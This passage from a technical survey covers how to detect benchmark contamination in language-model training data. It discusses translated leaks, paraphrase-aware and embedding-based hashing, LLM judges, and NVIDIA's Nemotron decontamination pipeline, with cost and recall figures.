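| Qwen3 1.7B, MMLU | 55.3 | 56.0 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 33.2 | 38.1 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B, MMLU | 22.0 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| Mistral 7B, XQuAD | 30.2 | 45.5 | 27.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, XQuAD | 45.7 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XQuAD | 36.4 | 45.9 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
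| Gemma 3 1B, XQuAD | 36.4 | 48.1 | 57.7 | 60.6 |

MMLU scores rose at every step for all four models. Random variation alone would produce this about once in 330,000 experiments, so the trend is probably real. The size of each gain is less certain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that changing only the random seed moved a fine-tuned model's score on their Greek benchmark by up to 7.7 points, and three of the four MMLU gains are below 10. Gemma started below the 25% expected from guessing and ended only slightly above it.

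It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the leaked answers. Abbas and colleagues added the Arabic items to a fixed amount of English, so models with a higher dose also had more practice at multiple-choice questions. Comparing scores on leaked and unleaked items at the 50% dose could have helped separate the two effects, but they report only overall scores.

Mistral broke the pattern, with the largest gain on MMLU, at 11.3 points, but a collapse in its XQuAD score at the full dose. Abbas and colleagues propose detecting translated leaks by measuring how often a model gives the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French. Between no dose and the full dose, this share rose from 24% to 31% for Mistral, compared with 9% to 49% for Qwen, 18% to 35% for Llama and 27% to 85% for Gemma. Mistral therefore showed the smallest change despite gaining the most on MMLU. Gemma's agreement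 is also hard to interpret, because with 28% accuracy it must be giving the same wrong answer across languages most of the time, perhaps by favouring one letter.

Two existing English-only tests mostly missed the Arabic leaks, though one picked up a strong signal in Llama at the 50% dose. None of the models trained on the English test items, so we can't tell whether these tests would have caught a direct leak.

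### Filter first, then translate

Many training corpora now contain machine translations of English web pages. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English documents into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. If one of the English documents quotes an MMLU question, a search for runs of 8 to 13 words can find the question in the original but will almost always miss it in the translations, of which there can be up to 36.

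Idahl and colleagues ran this search on the English documents and flagged 34,969 of them, or about 0.02%. Two-thirds of these matched BoolQ, a reading test. Because BoolQ's passages come from Wikipedia, many of the matching documents may contain only a passage and no question. The released corpus still includes translations of the flagged documents because they considered the risk low. If each flagged document appears in all 36 languages, the corpus contains about 1.3 million of these translations.

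To check the risk, they trained two small models on the English documents, one with the flagged documents included and one with them removed, and found no consistent difference. This is weak evidence about the translations, since both models trained on English. The five benchmarks they tested also account for less than a tenth of the matches and don't include BoolQ or MMLU.

Users of the corpus can still fix this because each translation keeps the identifier of its source document. They can search the English originals and remove every translation of a match. *ReasonXL* (2026), a reasoning dataset in five languages, handled duplicates the same way. Identical English samples had become different texts after translation, so *ReasonXL* removed the duplicates in English and applied the list of removals to the other languages.

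Kirouane and Petrocheilos also checked for overlap in English. Their Greek mathematics test is largely a translation of GSM8K, and one of their training sets kept the English originals of its questions. They compared these originals with the English GSM8K items and found no shared run of 13 words. Sketches can be compared in the same way, so a developer should build them from the source text before translating it. This doesn't help with a page that somebody else translated, because the developer has no original to search.

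### Translating the benchmark

For such pages, a developer can translate the benchmark into many languages and put every version in the lookup table, so that one pass over the corpus can check them all. This takes little computation because benchmarks are small. MMLU's test set is 6.7 megabytes, or roughly 1.7 million tokens. At the 1,000 tokens per second that Idahl and colleagues report for one of their translation models, 36 translations would take about 17 hours on one GPU, or 40 hours if the translations need 2.4 times as many tokens as the English. The lookup table for Li and colleagues' wireless benchmark took up 2.5 megabytes, so the original and 36 translations would need about 92 megabytes.

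Some translated versions of benchmarks already exist. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that 56% of their datasets, counted once per language, were translations from English. Published translations can leak word for word like any other test, and indexing them would catch those copies. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) did this for machine translation, using MinHash to compare training sentences with over 850,000 evaluation sentences in all their languages. Its Jaccard cutoff of 0.9 is strict, because replacing two words in a 25-word sentence lowers the similarity to 0.85 even with single words as shingles.

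Such checks seem rare among general-purpose models. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 recent releases and found reported contamination analyses for only three. None of those analyses covers leaks across languages.

This remedy can fail because two translators rarely choose the same words. Another good translation of the problem about Marie is "Marie prépare 240 petits pains et les met dans des boîtes de 16. Combien de boîtes peut-elle remplir ?" It shares five of the first translation's 14 five-word shingles, for a Jaccard similarity of 5/24, or 0.21. With 14 bands of eight values, the pair has about a 5 in 100,000 chance of becoming a candidate. Containment is 36%, so a containment test with short shingles could still catch the pair.

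If the benchmark is translated into the corpus's language, the search has to find a paraphrase instead of a translation, which is easier but still often fails. Indexing several translations per language would help. A sentence with ten places that each have two acceptable wordings has 1,024 possible translations, but a short shingle covers only one or two of those places, so a few translations can contain many of the shingles found across all 1,024.

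### Translating the corpus

The alternative is to translate the corpus into English and search it for the original benchmark. This takes far more computation, but a developer has to do it only once. The developer could sketch the English version, discard the text and check later benchmarks against the sketches without translating anything else.

Idahl and colleagues used large translation models to produce 2.2 trillion tokens in 3.1 million GPU-hours. Their smaller models translated about 700 million words in 23 hours on two GPUs. The estimates below assume the same speeds for translation into English.

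| What to translate | Approximate GPU-hours | What a new benchmark requires |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, into 36 languages | 17 to 40 | New translations and another pass over the corpus |
| A trillion words of corpus, with small models | 66,000 | A search of the English version or its sketch |
| A trillion tokens of corpus, with large models | 1.4 million | A search of the English version or its sketch |

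Translating back into English doesn't restore the original wording either. If "rolls" comes back as "buns" and "packs" as "puts", the problem about Marie keeps seven of its 13 five-word shingles but no run of 13 words.

Using the surviving tokens to decide which pages to translate might take less compute. At the rates assumed earlier, 10,000 items like the one about Marie would each match 10,000 pages. Translating these 100 million pages, at 1,000 words each, would take the small models about 6,600 GPU-hours, compared with 660,000 for all 10 billion. But this works only for items with distinctive numbers, names or formulas, which a question like "Where do you buy vegetables?" lacks.

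## Can a sketch of meaning catch what a sketch of wording misses?

A developer can translate a corpus into English so that a sketch of its wording has something to match, or leave the text alone and change the vectors. Random projection and SimHash roughly preserve the cosine similarity between any vectors. In the sketches described so far, each word or shingle has its own coordinate, so a translation that shares no words with a test item has a cosine of 0 with it. A better hash function would only estimate that 0 more accurately. But if two texts with the same meaning have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, the same hash functions will usually make them a candidate pair. Such vectors can come from word statistics, paraphrase tables or neural networks.

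### Random indexing as a model of word meaning

Random indexing began as a way to give each word a vector by adding up the index vectors of its contexts, which can be whole texts or neighbouring words. Sahlgren bases the method on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words close in meaning usually appear in similar contexts. If "loaves" and "buns" both occur near "baker" and "oven", they can get similar vectors even if no text contains both.

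Researchers tested these vectors on questions from TOEFL, an English exam for foreign students, that ask which of four options is a synonym of a given word. Sahlgren reports scores of 64.5% to 67%, compared with 64.4% for a method based on singular value decomposition and 64.5% for foreign applicants to US colleges. Reducing words to their dictionary forms raised the score to 72%.

So the vectors capture some meaning, but the program chose the wrong word more than a quarter of the time. Words with similar contexts can also differ in ways that matter in a test item. "Buys" and "sells" occur in much the same contexts, but replacing one with the other changes the answer to the baker problem.

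The method can link two languages if each text and its translation share an index vector. If "boxes" occurs in 100 English texts and "boîtes" in 80 French ones, and these include 70 translated pairs, the two words' vectors have a cosine of about 70/√(100 × 80), or 0.78. Sahlgren reports that bilingual word lists extracted from translated texts this way overlapped by around 60% with lists compiled by hand.

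We can search for test items by representing each text as the sum of its words' vectors. However, these vectors change as the corpus grows, so early and late copies of the same question would get different sums, as they do with idf weights. Freezing the vectors solves this and makes merging exact again, but words that first appear after the freeze have no vector.

### Paraphrase tables inside the hash function

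Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko (2012), in *Using paraphrases for improving first story detection in news and Twitter*, built synonyms directly into LSH. Their program reads a stream of documents and flags the first one about each new event. A document looks new if its cosine similarity to every earlier document is low, so a report of a "blast" may look new even after a report of the same "explosion".

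They changed SimHash as follows:

1. Make a matrix Q with a 1 for each pair of words that are paraphrases of each other, counting each word as a paraphrase of itself.
2. Replace the dot product of two documents' word vectors x and y with yᵀQx, so that a pair of paraphrases counts like a shared word.
3. Transform each document once, when it arrives, into x′ = Q^(1/2)x. Ordinary dot products between transformed documents then equal yᵀQx.
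4. Compute the sign bits of x′ in the usual way.

The exact square root of Q would usually spread each document over most of the vocabulary, so they used an approximation with no more non-zero entries than Q:

Q^(1/2)[i, j] ≈ Q[i, j] / √(½ Σₖ (Q[i, k] + Q[k, j]))

If "explosion" and "blast" are paraphrases only of each other, all four entries for this pair are 1/√2. Each word then becomes 0.71 of "explosion" plus 0.71 of "blast", so the hash functions give the same output for both. The approximation is exact when words fall into separate groups of synonyms, but many words have several meanings and so belong to more than one group.

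The method works on a stream because it needs only the current document and a fixed table of paraphrases. Petrović and colleagues combined it with Van Durme and Lall's pool of random numbers, using 70 hash tables with 13 sign bits each. They tested it on 278,108 news documents and 50 million tweets. The scores below combine missed first stories and false alarms, so lower is better.

| Source of paraphrases | News | Twitter |
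|---|---|---|
| None (best comparable system) | 0.706 | 0.694 |
| WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of synonyms | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| Word pairs extracted from news | 0.642 | 0.739 |
| Word pairs extracted from translated texts | 0.575 | 0.729 |

Paraphrases helped on news, but none of the differences on Twitter were statistically significant. The ranking of the three sources is also uncertain because the news scores are noisy. For example, adding 20% random word pairs to the best table worsened its score to 0.672, while adding 30% improved it to 0.565 (lower is better).

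The program correctly matched two tweets about the same Russian plane crash because it treated "officials" and "authorities" as paraphrases. But it also treated "ceiling" and "roof" as paraphrases, so it wrongly matched a tweet about the US debt ceiling with "The roof the roof the roof is on fire!"

The matrix could also hold translations. The English and French versions of the problem about Marie's rolls have a cosine of 0.15. If the matrix linked 11 pairs of words, such as "boxes" and "boîtes", the cosine would rise to 0.88. Without the pairs for "boxes", "rolls", "packs" and "of", it would be 0.49. Linking "rolls" to the French "pains" would also bring English texts about aches and pains closer to the problem, a side effect similar to that of linking "ceiling" and "roof".

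Word pairs can't capture a paraphrase that replaces "makes" with "come out of an oven". Petrović and colleagues note that the matrix could also include phrases, though someone would have to list every phrase in advance.

### Soft matching of word sequences

Adding up word vectors also discards word order. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, keep the order and let individual words vary. They index the corpus with a suffix array, a sorted list of the sequences that start at each position in the text, which makes exact sequences quick to find. To search for "olympics gold medal", their program:

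1. Lists words whose vectors are similar to that of "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus.
2. Extends each with words similar to "gold" and drops any sequence that the corpus doesn't contain.
3. Does the same for "medal".

The second step matters because the number of possible variants grows exponentially with query length. With this step and two related shortcuts, each additional word multiplies the number of lookups by 2.3 instead of 5.2. Ten more words multiply it by about 4,000 instead of 14 million.

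A match's score depends mainly on its least similar pair of words. For example, "gold" and "bronze" have a cosine of 0.63, "medal" and "medals" have 0.85, and the phrases they form score 0.62. The program can also skip or insert words, with a smaller penalty for words like "the".

On 1.4 trillion tokens of English web text, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index took 54 hours to build on one large machine and takes up 21.6 terabytes, 6.7 of which are the text itself. It is not a small sketch, but a developer can use it to check new benchmarks without another pass over the corpus.

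Yoneda and colleagues checked 2,564 items from seven benchmarks, marking an item as dirty if at least 80% of its ten-token runs had a match scoring 0.6 or more. Exact search flagged 338 items, and soft search added 36. They checked the 36 by hand and confirmed 29. Eighteen of those had small changes such as an extra comma, and 11 had the same wording with different numbers. One of these 11 test items asks for the larger of two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11. The corpus had the same question with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

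The small number of additional matches doesn't show that paraphrases are rare. The method compares words one by one, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would also have trouble with the paraphrases described earlier, which move whole clauses. Because its word vectors are English, it can't match translations.

### Hashing neural embeddings

A neural embedding model encodes a whole passage, so it can take both context and word order into account. The word "ceiling" can affect the embedding differently in a text about government debt than in one about a house. Multilingual models also learn to place translations close together, so an English question can match a French page without a dictionary.

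SimHash works on embeddings without any changes. Consider an index with 100 tables, each of which files a text under a key of 16 sign bits. Two texts become a candidate pair if all 16 bits agree in at least one table. For a pair with a cosine of 0.8:

1. By the SimHash formula, each bit agrees with probability 0.795.
2. All 16 bits in a table agree with probability 0.795¹⁶, or about 0.0256.
3. The pair fails to match in all 100 tables with probability 0.9744¹⁰⁰, or about 0.075.
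4. The index therefore finds the pair about 92% of the time.

The same calculation gives the chance for other similarities.

| Cosine similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 61% |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.4 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0 | 0.15% |

About 6% of texts with a cosine of 0.4 to a test item also become candidates. If 1% of 10 billion documents were that similar, they would add 6 million candidates. Documents with a cosine of 0 would add about 15 million more. This is because 16 bits allow only 65,536 keys, so each lookup retrieves about 153,000 documents.

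The program can also use the sign bits to remove most of these false candidates. Each document has 1,600 bits, and the share that match between two texts gives an estimate of their cosine, with a standard deviation of 0.02 when the cosine is 0.8 and 0.035 when it is 0.4. The program therefore doesn't need to keep the embeddings. The bits take up 200 bytes per document, or 2 terabytes for 10 billion documents, compared with 20 terabytes for embeddings of 1,024 two-byte numbers.

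LSH may not be needed for speed, because GPUs are so well suited to multiplying vectors. Comparing 10,000 test items with 10 billion such embeddings takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A GPU that performs 10¹⁴ per second could do this in about half an hour, plus the time to read the embeddings from disk. Computing the embeddings takes far longer.

Long pages remain a problem, because the embedding of a whole page mostly reflects its main subject, and a short question may barely affect it. Cutting a 6-kilobyte page into 512-byte windows that start every 256 bytes gives about 23 windows. For 10 billion such pages, the windows' sign bits would take up 46 terabytes, not much less than the 60 terabytes of text.

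The sketch also depends on the embedding model. A developer who switches to a better model has to embed the whole corpus again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) points out a related dependency in an earlier pipeline for NVIDIA's Nemotron models, where the embedding model determines which training examples stay in the data.

### An embedding search of Olmo 3's training data

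Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find the semantic duplicates described earlier. They embedded 260 gigabytes of text with an 8-billion-parameter model, which took about two days on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. That text covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data.

At the same speed, embedding the full pretraining data would take roughly 38,000 GPU-hours, or 38 hours on a thousand GPUs. The 60 terabytes in the example above would take about 89,000 GPU-hours, or twice that with overlapping windows. Translating the same pages into English with small models would take about 660,000 GPU-hours, by the estimate in the previous section. Embedding a whole corpus is expensive for a research group but feasible for a large developer.

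They compared every test item with every embedded text, without hashing, and asked a language model to judge a sample of the most similar pairs. Below a cosine of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60% to 85% above 0.8.

No single similarity cutoff separates duplicates from other texts. A high cutoff misses many duplicates, and even among pairs scoring above 0.8, 15% to 40% were not duplicates. For ZebraLogic, a logic-grid benchmark, most of the high-similarity texts other than exact copies were much easier puzzles of the same kind. The closest match is often not a duplicate either. It was one for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, while 76% had a duplicate among the 100 closest matches from each dataset.

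This also limits hashing. The index with 100 tables would find a duplicate at a cosine of 0.6 only 31% of the time. Adding tables would raise that rate, but it would also bring in more texts from the range where few are duplicates.

A cutoff that works for one model or subject may fail for another. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) tested decontamination rules on 16 collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. At a cosine cutoff of 0.80, 52 of 59 sampled removals were different problems from the test items they matched. No cutoff tested between 0.80 and 0.98 reached the 90% precision target. Mathematics problems often share most of their wording but differ in a number or condition, which may explain part of the gap. Spiesberger and colleagues also used a broader definition of a duplicate, which raises the share of pairs that count as duplicates.

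Recall also depends on the choice of model. When Spiesberger and colleagues used UniXcoder, an embedding model for code, with a cutoff of 0.8, they found only 0.20% of the MBPP duplicates they had found with the larger model.

### How reliable is the judge?

Because similarity can't settle whether two problems are the same, Spiesberger and colleagues left the decision to a judge, Gemini 3 Flash. They labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure its errors:

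- It accepted at least 96% of the pairs in which the training text posed the same problem, in the same or different words.
- When the training text posed a more general problem that covered the test item, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP.
- It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs in each category of non-duplicates.

The rate at which the judge accepts non-duplicates matters most when duplicates are rare. Suppose the judge accepts 96% of duplicates and 5% of other pairs. If 40 of 100 candidates are duplicates, about 93% of the pairs it accepts are correct. If only one in 100 is a duplicate, about 16% are correct. The judge therefore needs a shortlist with a high share of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, check the pairs the first judge accepted.

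They also trained smaller open models on the judge's labels. These found 84% of the labelled duplicates for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP, with a precision of at least 97%. Duplicates made up 25% of the test sets, so precision would be lower on a typical shortlist, where they are rarer. The figures measure agreement with the judge, and the smaller models may have learned some of its mistakes.

An embedding search can find copies that an n-gram check misses, even when nobody has paraphrased them. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, an n-gram check found 26 contaminated pairs, and people reviewing candidates from an embedding search then confirmed 42 more. Most of the 68 pairs were exact or lightly reformatted copies of AIME-2024 problems, so the embedding search probably found many copies that a better n-gram check could also have found.

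### Nemotron 3.5: n-grams, embeddings and a judge

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines all these steps. In October 2026, NVIDIA reported using it to check the models' post-training data against 30 benchmarks:

1. Reduce each training sample to its problem statement and remove text that recurs across the dataset.
2. Compare it with each test question by the share of the question's runs of 8 and 13 words that it contains, and by the cosine of their embeddings. The embeddings cover 512-byte windows, and the highest cosine between any two windows counts.
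3. For each question, shortlist the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two for each signal. Drop pairs with an n-gram overlap below 0.5 and a cosine below 0.75.
4. Have Claude Opus 4.6 classify each remaining pair and rate from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
5. Remove the sample if the judge calls it contaminated with a rating of 3 or 4.

The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 1,808 test questions, 6% of the total, including a quarter of the problems in MATH-500. Some were Chinese translations of these problems, and some of the translations asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. Other samples repeated command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark with different file paths.

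Only about 3% of the pairs that reached the judge were severe contamination, so removing everything on the shortlist would have discarded mostly harmless samples.

NVIDIA estimated recall by altering every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA) in 13 ways. For seven of these changes, the table shows the percentage of altered questions that at least one of the three signals recovered.

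| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Buried among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrased | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translated | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Cropped to the beginning | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| Made more abstract | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words dropped | 67.1 | 55.3 |

Recovery was much higher with the judge. Across all 13 changes, the judge recovered 87.5% of the Terminal-Bench variants and 79.1% of the GPQA variants, with one false alarm among 12,763 unrelated questions. Embeddings alone, with a cutoff of 0.85, recovered 61.2% and 47.4%, and n-grams alone recovered about a quarter.

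Finding translations depended especially on the judge, which recovered nearly all of those found. The multilingual embeddings were a poor substitute for it at the cutoff used in the test. Measuring windows in bytes may not help, because most Hindi characters take three bytes in UTF-8 and English letters take one, so a 512-byte window holds much less of a Hindi question than of its English original.

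In real data, the judge checks only the shortlisted samples. NVIDIA warns that the pipeline always keeps a contaminated sample that falls below the similarity cutoffs or isn't among a question's top candidates. The shortlist has at most 24 samples per question, which keeps the number of judgements manageable however large the corpus is. But if that limit applies to all the data at once, a single run would keep most copies of a question that appears a hundred times.

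Web searches have the same weakness. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) look for multiple-choice questions online by sending each question and its answer to a search engine and having a language model judge the results. With Google and GPT-5, precision was 86%, but the reported scores imply a recall of only about 56%. Balepur and colleagues found that Google's API returned only some of the pages that people could find with its public search engine, so the model had no chance to judge the rest.
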